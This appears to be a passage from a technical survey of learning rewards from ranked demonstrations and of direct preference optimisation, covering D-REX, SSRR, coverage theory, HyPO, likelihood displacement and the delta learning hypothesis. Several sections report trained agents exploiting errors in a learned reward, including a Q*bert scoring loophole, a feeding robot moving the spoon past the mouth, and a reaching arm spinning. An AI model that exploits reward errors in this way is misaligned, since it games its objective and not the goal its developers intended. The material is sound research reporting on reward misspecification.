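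*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for anyone to rank the attempts. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions, much as SFT copies responses. It then replaces a growing share of the policy's actions with random ones and records attempts at each share. Attempts with a smaller share of random actions rank higher, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking.

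The copy usually plays about as well as the average demonstration, so the ranking covers play from random up to roughly that level. The method gives positive weights to features that become rarer as noise increases and negative weights to those that become more common. It relies on these trends continuing above the demonstrator's level.

The team used one demonstration for each robot task and ten for each game. They also trained a control agent on the games that received a reward of 1 for every time step it survived.

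| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. But the survival reward, which used no demonstrations, did the same on Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert. Success in those games is therefore weak evidence that D-REX inferred what the demonstrator was trying to do. On Q*bert, D-REX also exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

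Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing evidence. An agent can survive in both games by doing nothing, so it learns almost nothing about playing from the survival reward.

D-REX also needed help on Atari, so the researchers added four recordings of an idle player for each game and ranked them last. Without these, the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards.

### A sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator

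The D-REX paper also proves when a learned reward is certain to produce a policy better than the demonstrations' average. It assumes that the fitted reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The condition is

value of the best policy − average value of the demonstrations > ε_Φ + 2 × ‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

A policy's value is its expected total true reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. The term ‖ε‖∞ is the fitted reward's largest error in any state. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference, across all features, between a feature's expected discounted total under the best policy and under the learned policy.

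The demonstrator must therefore fall short of the best policy by more than these errors could make the learned policy fall short. The factor of 2 covers the possibility that the fitted reward is too low for the best policy and too high for the learned one. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors over time. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every state can leave the learned policy's return up to 2 below the best policy's.

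If the learned policy really does maximise the fitted reward, the condition holds even without ε_Φ, because the truly best policy can't score higher on the fitted reward than the learned one does. The four-response example involves a single choice, so γ can be 0, and the condition becomes

best true reward − data's average reward > 2 × largest error

When D is worth 5, the fit is exact, so the left side is 3, the right side is 0 and the guarantee holds. When D is worth 0, the best response is C, so the left side is 1. The error on D is 5, so the right side is 10 and there is no guarantee.

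The theorem states a precise condition, but comparisons alone can't confirm that a learner meets it, because the largest error is taken over every state, including those that no demonstration reached. The theorem's guarantee concerns the average demonstration. The same proof works for the best demonstration if its value replaces the average, but the condition is then harder to meet.

Brown and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the learner's features. Each comparison then rules out every set of weights that would put the pair in the wrong order. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that each random comparison removes half of the wrong weights that remain, so seven remove over 99%. However, the comparisons don't show that the same weights apply to unseen responses.

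Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, found a further weakness in D-REX, which uses only the order of the noise levels. If three attempts have 0%, 1% and 100% noise, its training places the second attempt's reward halfway between the other two, as it would if that attempt had 50% noise. In ten simulated tasks, performance fell along an S-shaped curve as noise increased, and the curve differed from task to task.

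Their method, SSRR, estimates this curve and fits the reward to it. Its rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94 on HalfCheetah and 0.97 on Ant, compared with about 0.85 and 0.62 for D-REX. On three robot tasks, its policies improved on the demonstrations by 141% to 192%, compared with 39% to 89% for D-REX. SSRR also taught a physical robot a table tennis stroke that returned the ball 32% faster and with 40% more topspin than the human demonstrator's stroke.

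### Does the fitted reward track the goal?

Researchers still use this way of learning rewards. *TROFI* (2025), for example, applies T-REX to a ranked part of a fixed dataset and then uses the fitted reward to label the rest. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed that high accuracy on held-out comparisons can be a badly misleading test of such a reward.

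One study fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks, labeled according to a known true reward. It then trained one policy on the fitted reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with fitted reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
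| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the fitted reward gave a higher score to the policy trained on it than to the policy trained on the true reward, even though the first policy behaved worse. Poor training of the policies therefore doesn't explain these failures.

The feeding robot is a physical version of response D. Most of the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction nearly always went with a better result. The fitted reward depended on the direction of movement, not the distance to the mouth, so it was even higher when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. The new comparisons didn't expose this error because they came from the same kinds of attempts.

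The reaching robot shows that a trend can also involve the wrong feature. Its true reward depended only on effort and the distance to the target, but the learner's inputs also included joint angles and speeds, which happened to correlate with success. The trained robot folded its arm and spun rapidly. It performed much better when the irrelevant features were removed. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this mistake reward confusion, meaning that the learner relies on a correlation in the training data that doesn't reflect the real goal.

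One precaution is to keep many reward functions that fit the comparisons instead of only one. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) fix the learned features and sample different weights for them, favouring weights that explain the comparisons well. They can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. A policy's quality is uncertain if it earns a high reward under some samples and a low one under others. They propose using this uncertainty to detect policies that exploit errors in the reward.

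How well this works depends on the features. With only thoroughness and clarity, and plenty of labels, every sample would have weights close to 1 and 2 and would wrongly put D's value at about 5. If the learner also had a feature for thoroughness above 1, that feature would be zero for A, B and C, so the labels would provide no information about its weight, and D's value would vary widely across samples. That variation would be a warning, but finding out whether D is worth 5 or 0 would still require a comparison that includes D or another response with more than one unit of thoroughness.

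## Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs

T-REX fits a reward to comparisons and then searches for behaviour that scores well on it. DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry model but skips the search, so it can change the probability of D only by adjusting the probabilities of A, B and C.

### Turning the objective into a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the solution of the KL-penalised objective:

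new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

The usual derivation, which Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) set out in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, reads this equation backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a given policy would be the best one:

reward of y = β × log(probability of y / reference probability of y) + β × log Z

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Since Z is the same for every response to a prompt, the last term cancels. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is therefore

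loss = −log σ( β × log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β × log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

where π is the policy's probability and π_ref the reference model's. The quantity β × log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] is called the implicit reward of y. When training begins, the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted chance of preferring either response is 50%. Training then changes the policy until its predictions match the labels.

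The loss can be computed exactly from the pairs, and it doesn't matter which model or person wrote them. Lanchantin and colleagues count both as advantages over methods that estimate the reward from samples. They also note that there is no theoretical guarantee that a lower loss raises the expected reward by any particular amount, or at all.

### What the pairs leave open

Suppose DPO has unlimited labels on A, B and C, and β is 0.25. The loss is lowest when B is 33 times as likely as A and C is 36 times as likely as B. These ratios don't involve D, so the following policies all fit the pairs perfectly.

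| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward if D is worth 5 | Average reward if D is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D rare | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.972 | under 0.001 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| D half the time | under 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.486 | 0.5 | 3.99 | 1.49 |
| D usual | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.062 | 0.936 | 4.87 | 0.19 |

The "D usual" and "D rare" policies have the same loss. "D usual" is the correct solution of the KL-penalised objective if D is worth 5, while "D rare" is almost exactly the correct solution if D is worth 0, as it was when too much thoroughness did harm.

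*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this property likelihood underdetermination. It adds that the updates shrink towards zero once the gap between a chosen and a rejected response is large enough, whatever their absolute probabilities. If both responses have become unlikely by then, the loss does not push their probabilities back up.

A high score on held-out comparisons can't show whether a policy finds a better response than any in its data, either. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies how often a policy's implicit rewards order a pair correctly. It warns that this accuracy doesn't establish that the policy writes better responses, because both responses in a pair can lose probability while the ratio of their probabilities improves. The three policies in the table would order any pair drawn from A, B and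 C equally well.

### A near-perfect fit with probability left over

Song, Swamy and colleagues prove in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that this freedom can make DPO fail even when its implicit rewards are nearly right in absolute terms, not just relative to one another. Their counterexample has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The reference model writes only y₁ and y₂, so no pair contains y₃.

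Suppose the reference model writes y₁ and y₂ equally often, β is 1, and the best policy under the true rewards writes y₁ 75% of the time and y₂ 25% of the time. If DPO's implicit rewards for y₁ and y₂ are each 0.1 too low, each probability is exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, times what it should be. The policy then writes y₁ 67.9% of the time and y₂ 22.6% of the time, and the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, the same error in the rewards would give y₃ 63%.

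The fit looks excellent on any test of y₁ and y₂, because their ratio is exactly right and the DPO loss is at its minimum. But the KL-penalised objective is minus infinity, because the policy sometimes writes a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

The infinity comes entirely from the KL penalty, so y₃ could be a good or a bad response. Real language models give nearly every text some probability, which makes the penalty finite, but a small error on familiar responses can still put substantial probability on an unfamiliar one.

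Xie, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, seem to claim the opposite. They describe DPO and other offline methods as "fundamentally limited" to behaviour that the initial model and the data support well. But their definition of DPO sets the loss to infinity for any policy that can produce a response the reference model never produces. Under that definition, y₃ must have zero probability, which rules out the counterexample. Song and colleagues' proof depends on not having this rule.

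Neither definition settles what happens to a response like D, which is rare but possible. Xie and colleagues show that when there are just two responses and the reference model rarely writes the better one, DPO can need a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with 1/β to come close to the best policy. So their claim is best read as one about reliably finding good behaviour. DPO may still drift into poorly supported behaviour, but that doesn't mean it will find the best of it.

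### How much the data must cover

Song and colleagues use coverage to state when DPO can be trusted. They assume that the reference model wrote the responses in the pairs. Global coverage requires a number C_global such that, for every possible policy π, every prompt and every response y,

π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ C_global

A policy could always write the reference model's rarest response, so C_global is at least 1 divided by the probability the reference model gives that response. Local coverage requires the same inequality, with a constant C_local, only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is below a chosen limit.

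Let J be the KL-penalised objective under the true reward, and let ε be the fitted reward's average squared error on responses from the reference model. The two guarantees are, up to constant factors,

J(best policy) − J(DPO policy) ≤ C_global × √ε

J(best policy) − J(RLHF policy) ≤ C_local × √ε

The coverage constants appear because ε measures errors on responses drawn from the reference model, whereas performance depends on errors on responses drawn from the trained policy. If the trained policy generates a response 1,000 times as often as the reference model does, an error on that response has 1,000 times as much weight in performance as in ε.

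Local coverage can be enough for RLHF because its rewards are bounded and its KL penalty limits how far the policy can move. The reward model is a separate function whose output developers routinely clip or rescale, so every reward lies between −R′ and some R′. Under the best policy for that reward and penalty, the log of the ratio between a response's new and old probability is reward/β − log Z. Each term is at most R′/β in absolute value, so the KL divergence is at most 2R′/β.

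The other reason is that RLHF computes the penalty on the policy's own responses. If the policy starts to write y₃, y₃ appears in the samples and is penalised. DPO's loss also contains a reference model, but it compares the policy with that model only on responses in the pairs. DPO's implicit reward also grows without bound as π_ref(y) approaches zero. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if its reward model could give y₃ an unlimited reward.

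In the three-response example, C_global is infinite but C_local is 2. Any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy must give y₃ zero probability, and it can at most raise the probability of y₁ or y₂ from one half to one.

The theorem distinguishes the methods much less well in the four-response example. With rewards of up to 5 and β = 1, the KL limit is 10. A policy that always writes D has a divergence of log(1,000), about 6.9, which is within the limit. Both constants are therefore 1,000, and RLHF's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The difference between the constants matters for responses so rare that no policy within the limit can write them often. Exact wordings of long answers are usually that rare, but then C_local can be very large too. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and say their guarantee is useful only when the constant is reasonably small.

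### Adding a penalty on fresh responses

The analysis suggests a fix, which Song and colleagues call hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of fixed pairs. The current policy then generates responses to some prompts, and a penalty with weight λ discourages those that have become much more likely than they were under the reference model. These responses need no labels or reward model scores.

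They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts to summarise, using Pythia language models of two sizes. GPT-4 judged the summaries. The table shows averages over three training runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 |
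| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (2024), reported 46.2% for HyPO with the smaller model. Each method's result varies by about 2.5 points between runs, so a gap of four points is suggestive at best. The evidence for the larger model is stronger.

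The same team also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a general chat dataset. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 with DPO but barely changed, at 8.09, with HyPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO.

These results support the view that DPO drifts too far and that fresh samples can restrain it. They don't show that HyPO finds better responses than those in the pairs. The fresh samples are unlabelled, so the penalty discourages D equally whether it is worth 5 or 0. HyPO also had a lower win rate than PPO on TL;DR, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that a separate reward model may generalise better.

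### When chosen and rejected responses both become rarer

In practice, DPO often moves probability away from the responses in its data. Several groups, including Pal and colleagues in 2024, noticed that chosen responses tended to become less likely during training, along with the rejected ones. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

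To rule out complicated causes, the experiments used a single prompt, with a statement to agree or disagree with and one-token answers. In one test, training the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

This happens because of how a language model scores tokens. It represents the text so far as a list of numbers, h, and each token z as another list, W_z. The token's score is the inner product of the two. An update that favours "No" over "Never" moves h in the direction W_No − W_Never. Every other token's score rises or falls depending on how well its list aligns with that direction.

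A one-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can gain probability. Suppose W is −1.5 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes". The update moves h in the direction of W for "No" minus W for "Never", which is −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. The subtraction cancels what the two answers have in common, and the remaining difference points towards "Yes". If h starts at 0, all three answers have a probability of one third. When h reaches 2, "No" is 2.7 times as likely as "Never", which matches the label, but "No" has fallen to 1.8% and "Yes" has risen to 97.6%.

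For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is the inner product of H⁺ and H⁻ minus the squared length of H⁺. They ranked the pairs in a common preference dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. Training lowered the probability of the chosen responses more in groups with higher scores, and raised it in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which had earlier been proposed as an explanation, didn't predict the losses.

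Displacement can make a model worse at what it is being trained to do. The same team used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of responses that the model had written itself. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop.

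Later papers also find that the loss of probability is common, but they add little about the quality of the responses that gain it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen and rejected responses both became much less likely, and points to datasets where the two responses in a pair are nearly identical, such as two sentences about getting a coke from a cooler. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of each pair and found that it declined steadily during training. A modified loss kept it high on the same data, so the paper attributes the decline to the form of DPO's loss as well as to DPO's lack of fresh samples.

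### Whether the probability reaches D

Displacement is necessary for a policy to make D its usual response, because the probability has to come from A, B and C. In the "D usual" policy, C falls from 0.199 to 0.062 even though it usually wins against each response it is compared with. Song and colleagues argue on these grounds that lowering the probability of every response in the data can be desirable.

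Their argument requires shared features. Suppose the policy can only multiply each reference probability by exp(w · features / β) and rescale the results to add up to one. The labels fix the weights at 1 and 2, as they did for the fitted reward, so they also determine D's probability. At β = 0.25, DPO produces the "D usual" policy. It has learned to write a response that nobody demonstrated or compared, without sampling any responses during training.

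In the smallest example of Song and colleagues, three equally likely responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the preference pairs contain only the first two. The paper prints reward weights of 10 and 1, which would make the first response the best, but the argument works with the weights swapped. The rewards are then 1, 5.5 and 10, and at β = 1 DPO raises the probability of the unseen third response from 33% to about 99%.

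They also ran a larger simulation with 100 responses and 16 features. The 10,000 pairs came from 50 of the responses, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and RLHF lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised the probability of the unseen best response.

In this setting, the data has to cover the features rather than the responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* likewise defines coverage at the level of features. Pairs of only A and B would not determine D's reward, because they would show only that the weight on clarity is 1 higher than the weight on thoroughness. Many values of the two weights would fit, and they would give D very different rewards.

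Without shared features, D's probability depends on details of training. Suppose the policy stores a separate score for each response and converts the scores to probabilities. Each update raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves D's unchanged. Plain gradient descent then ends at the "D rare" policy, where D is even less likely than at the start. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly warns that however well training minimises the loss, the loss gives no explicit signal to make good responses missing from the pairs more likely.

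Song and colleagues observed a different result in a simulation with 500 unrelated responses, half of which did not appear in the pairs. The missing responses became more likely on average, although their rewards were random and some were as bad as any in the set. Both results are possible because the loss has the same value in each.

Language models fall somewhere between these extremes. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of a single update on one pair. The update made the chosen response and others with a similar meaning more likely, but hardly affected unrelated ones. With many pairs at once, the updates interfered with one another, which the paper suggests may cause displacement. This transfer between similar responses could make D more likely if the model represents D as similar to C.

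But *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability lost by the responses in a pair may go to other responses, particularly those that were already likely. This puts D at a disadvantage, because its starting probability is only one in a thousand.

### Leaving the data without a reason to improve

DPO also changes the policy on prompts where no improvement is possible. A policy identical to the reference model predicts a 50% preference for every pair, so changing it can nearly always lower the loss. Hu and colleagues consider a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. An ideal model's probabilities reflect people's preferences and give every response a nonzero chance. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if DPO brings the policy closer to the ideal on the poor prompts, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on the others.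 The same holds for a broad family of similar losses.

A common remedy for displacement is to add a term that, like SFT, rewards keeping the chosen responses likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that developers of the Llama models adopted it. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, such a term kept the refusal rate from dropping, but selecting pairs by their CHES score raised refusals more. The survey also cites work showing that higher probabilities for the chosen responses don't reliably improve a model and can make it worse.

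The four-response example shows why. If the extra term kept the policy close to "D rare", average reward would be about 1.9 lower than without the term when D is worth 5, and about 2.8 higher when D is worth 0. DPO on shared features produces D about 94% of the time in either case. It can move away from the responses in its data, but nothing in the loss ensures that this is an improvement. Finding out how often it is requires experiments, such as training on pairs in which even the chosen response is poor.

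## Training on pairs of weak responses

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that preference training can improve a model even when the model already writes better responses than both members of every training pair. Copying the chosen responses should make such a model worse, but the difference between two weak responses, which the paper calls the delta, can still show the direction of improvement. The hypothesis requires that SFT on the chosen responses doesn't help the model, and that preference training takes it beyond the quality of those responses.

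### Preferring three headings to two

In the simplest test, quality was the number of bold section headings in a response. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response. The table shows its average on new prompts after different kinds of training.

| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
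| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the labels reduced the number of headings, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the increase came from the preference for more headings, not from DPO in general. If more headings made a response better, the model's responses would have been far better than the best one in its data.

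But 81 headings is also a bad result by ordinary standards, since the model turned almost every word into a heading. The pairs contained no evidence that adding headings beyond the third improves a response. DPO continued the trend, just as it favours D in the four-response example whether D is worth 5 or 0. SFT on nine headings also produced more headings than its data contained, so not all of the excess is specific to preference training.

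### Students that outscore their data

For a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with responses from many models, and kept only responses from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then trained that model and the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of the remaining responses. In another experiment, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, so no chosen response came from a better model than the one being trained. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks.

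| Student and pairs | Before | SFT on chosen | DPO | DPO with labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 | not tested |
| Llama 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 | not tested |
| Llama 8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 63.2 |

DPO improved the average in every row, and SFT lowered it. The 8B model gained only about half a point, so the contrast with SFT and with reversed labels is more convincing than the gains.

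The model that improved most was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of the open model Tülu 3 that has been trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. Its developers had built preference data for it from the responses of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen 2.5 3B for every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B for every rejected one, without checking which was better. Training on these pairs raised the model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original data.

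Training the student to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses to Llama 3.2 1B's also raised its average, to 61.1. Preferring Qwen 1.5B's responses to Qwen 0.5B's raised it to 59.3, although Qwen 1.5B itself scores only 45.8. The same method raised another student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, from 50.0 to 55.0, while its developers' own preference data raised it to 54.8.

Labelling by model size was accurate enough. The labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9. But none of the Tülu experiments included reversed labels, so the evidence that the direction of the labels matters comes from the headings and the 8B Llama model.

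Models with similar averages can also score very differently on individual tasks. Qwen 3B averages 57.5, almost the same as the student, but it is much better at some tasks and worse at others.

| Benchmark | Student before | Qwen 3B | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.0 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 71.3 | 64.0 | 78.6 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.2 | 17.8 | 36.1 |
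| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.2 | 63.1 | 42.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 90.5 | 84.4 |

On seven of the 11 benchmarks, including GSM8K, IFEval and AlpacaEval, the student finished above both its own starting score and Qwen's, which is evidence that a student can exceed its data. The gain on MATH doesn't show this, because Qwen, which wrote the chosen responses, had twice the student's score there, and the student ended up well below it. The Llama pairs give even clearer evidence on GSM8K, where Llama 3B scores 75.7, slightly below the student's 76.0, and training raised the student to 81.5.

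### Why the difference can help when neither response does

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* derives the policy that minimises the DPO loss when one source writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones:

new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × (chosen source's probability of y / rejected source's probability of y)^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The formula depends on how much more often the chosen source writes a response than the rejected source does, not on how good either source is.

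Suppose the student in the four-response example supplies the chosen responses itself, as the 8B Llama model did, and a weaker model supplies the rejected ones. The weaker model writes A 70% of the time, B 25%, C 4.99% and D 0.01%. The ratios for A, B, C and D are about 0.71, 1.2, 4 and 10. At β = 0.25, the student's average reward rises from 1.70 to 3.31, which is above C's reward of 3. The student writes D 16% of the time.

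This calculation assumes unlimited pairs. Only one in a thousand of the student's responses is D, so D might never appear in a small dataset. The student would then have to infer D's ratio from features D shares with the responses that do appear.

Geng and colleagues prove a related result for a much simpler learner. Each input is a list of d random numbers, and its correct label is 1 if its inner product with a hidden list θ* is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A model labels inputs by the same rule, but with its own list θ in place of θ*. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*, so the cosine of that angle, α, measures its quality. α is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that performs at chance.

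Let the student's cosine be α₀, the better teacher's α_c and the worse teacher's α_r. Both teachers label every input. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If they agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from disagreements. With both teachers' lists scaled to length one, the average update moves the student in the direction

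v = θ_c − θ_r

The part of v that points along θ* has size α_c − α_r. This is positive whenever the better teacher really is better, however poor both may be. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors and could make the student's own errors worse. Moving along v improves the student at first if

(α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) − α₀ × overlap > 0

where the overlap is the inner product between the student's errors and the errors in v. "Errors" here means the part of each list at right angles to θ*, with the student's list also scaled to length one. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the overlap is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the condition holds if the overlap is below about 0.12. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen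 teacher pairs with these accuracies satisfy it.

The improvement that the theorem guarantees can be tiny. If the errors of the student and both teachers are at right angles to one another, stopping training at the best possible point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training for much longer turns the student towards v, and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below that of either teacher. This is the same danger as in the heading experiment.

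The theorem also doesn't explain why SFT on weak responses does harm. Under the same assumptions, briefly imitating the 70% teacher would raise the student's accuracy to as much as 81.8%, which is higher than it would reach by learning from the difference between the two teachers. Learning from the difference has an advantage when both teachers make the same mistakes, because shared errors cancel. Language models from one family probably do share many mistakes, but the theorem's randomly chosen teachers generally don't.

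### How good the chosen response must be

Geng and colleagues tested how large the difference in quality must be by training Tülu-3-8B-SFT on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated each model's responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Gains grew with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped little once they came from a model about as good as Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

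The student became worse than it was before training in two pairings, where the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and either the 32B or the 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training, which is the displacement that Razin and colleagues studied. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student then moves away from good behaviour.

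*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion with the same student. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five responses from worst to best. When the worst response was always the rejected one, choosing the best response instead of a low-ranked one raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. Still choosing the best response but rejecting a high-ranked one instead of the worst lowered the score only to 33.6.

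A further experiment separately varied the quality of the chosen responses and the gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap roughly the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4. The paper concludes that the chosen responses effectively limit what the model learns.

These experiments show that the quality of the chosen responses matters, but they don't show that it limits how good the student can get. Even pairs with low-ranked chosen responses roughly doubled the student's starting score of 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2. Quality also had a much smaller effect on some other tests. Replacing low-ranked chosen responses with the best ones raised the GSM8K score only from 79.3 to 80.4. Geng and colleagues averaged scores over 11 benchmarks, so a large effect on conversation would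 be less visible in their results.

The small effect of widening the gap also fits their plateau, since the gaps may already have been wide enough to reach it. The two papers measure gaps on different scales, so the gaps can't be compared directly.

The theoretical argument for the ceiling is weaker than the experimental evidence. Under the paper's formula, the trained policy exactly matches the chosen source if β is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses. At a lower β, the policy can go well past the chosen source. The paper also proves that a response missing from the pairs keeps its probability during training, but this can't be true of models with shared parameters, because a model trained on responses with two and three headings started writing 81.

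The rejected response also matters. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) compares 21 ways of building pairs from responses scored by a reward model, and reports that DPO works best when the rejected response scores about two standard deviations below the average for its prompt.

### Replications and released models

Later work has reproduced the effect in some settings but not in others. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it on mathematical reasoning with Nemotron-8B as the student. The chosen responses came from the 7B version of a reasoning model called s1 and the rejected ones from the 3B version, without any check of the answers. DPO on these pairs helped the student about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. SFT on the s1-7B responses made the student worse, while SFT on the DeepSeek-R1 responses improved it.

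They then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones. Results improved steadily in science and programming but barely changed in mathematics. This experiment can't settle the dispute over the quality of chosen responses, because using a stronger model for them also widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. Six students of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were trained on pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. Half the students got worse, and the rest stayed about the same or improved far less than they did on data from many models with a judge's labels. Other pairs of models gave similar results. OLMo2-1B-SFT, the model the original dataset was built for, gained 4.8 points from that dataset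 but lost 0.1 points on average when the responses came from a single pair of models.

Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as quality. Suppose a share p_c of the chosen source's responses have some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, and a share p_r of the rejected source's responses do. A classifier that looks only at this feature can identify the chosen response with accuracy

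½ + ½ × |p_c − p_r|

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. More pairs from the same two models don't help, because the difference in habits appears in all of them. For one pair of models, a classifier given only formatting could perfectly separate chosen from rejected answers to math problems.

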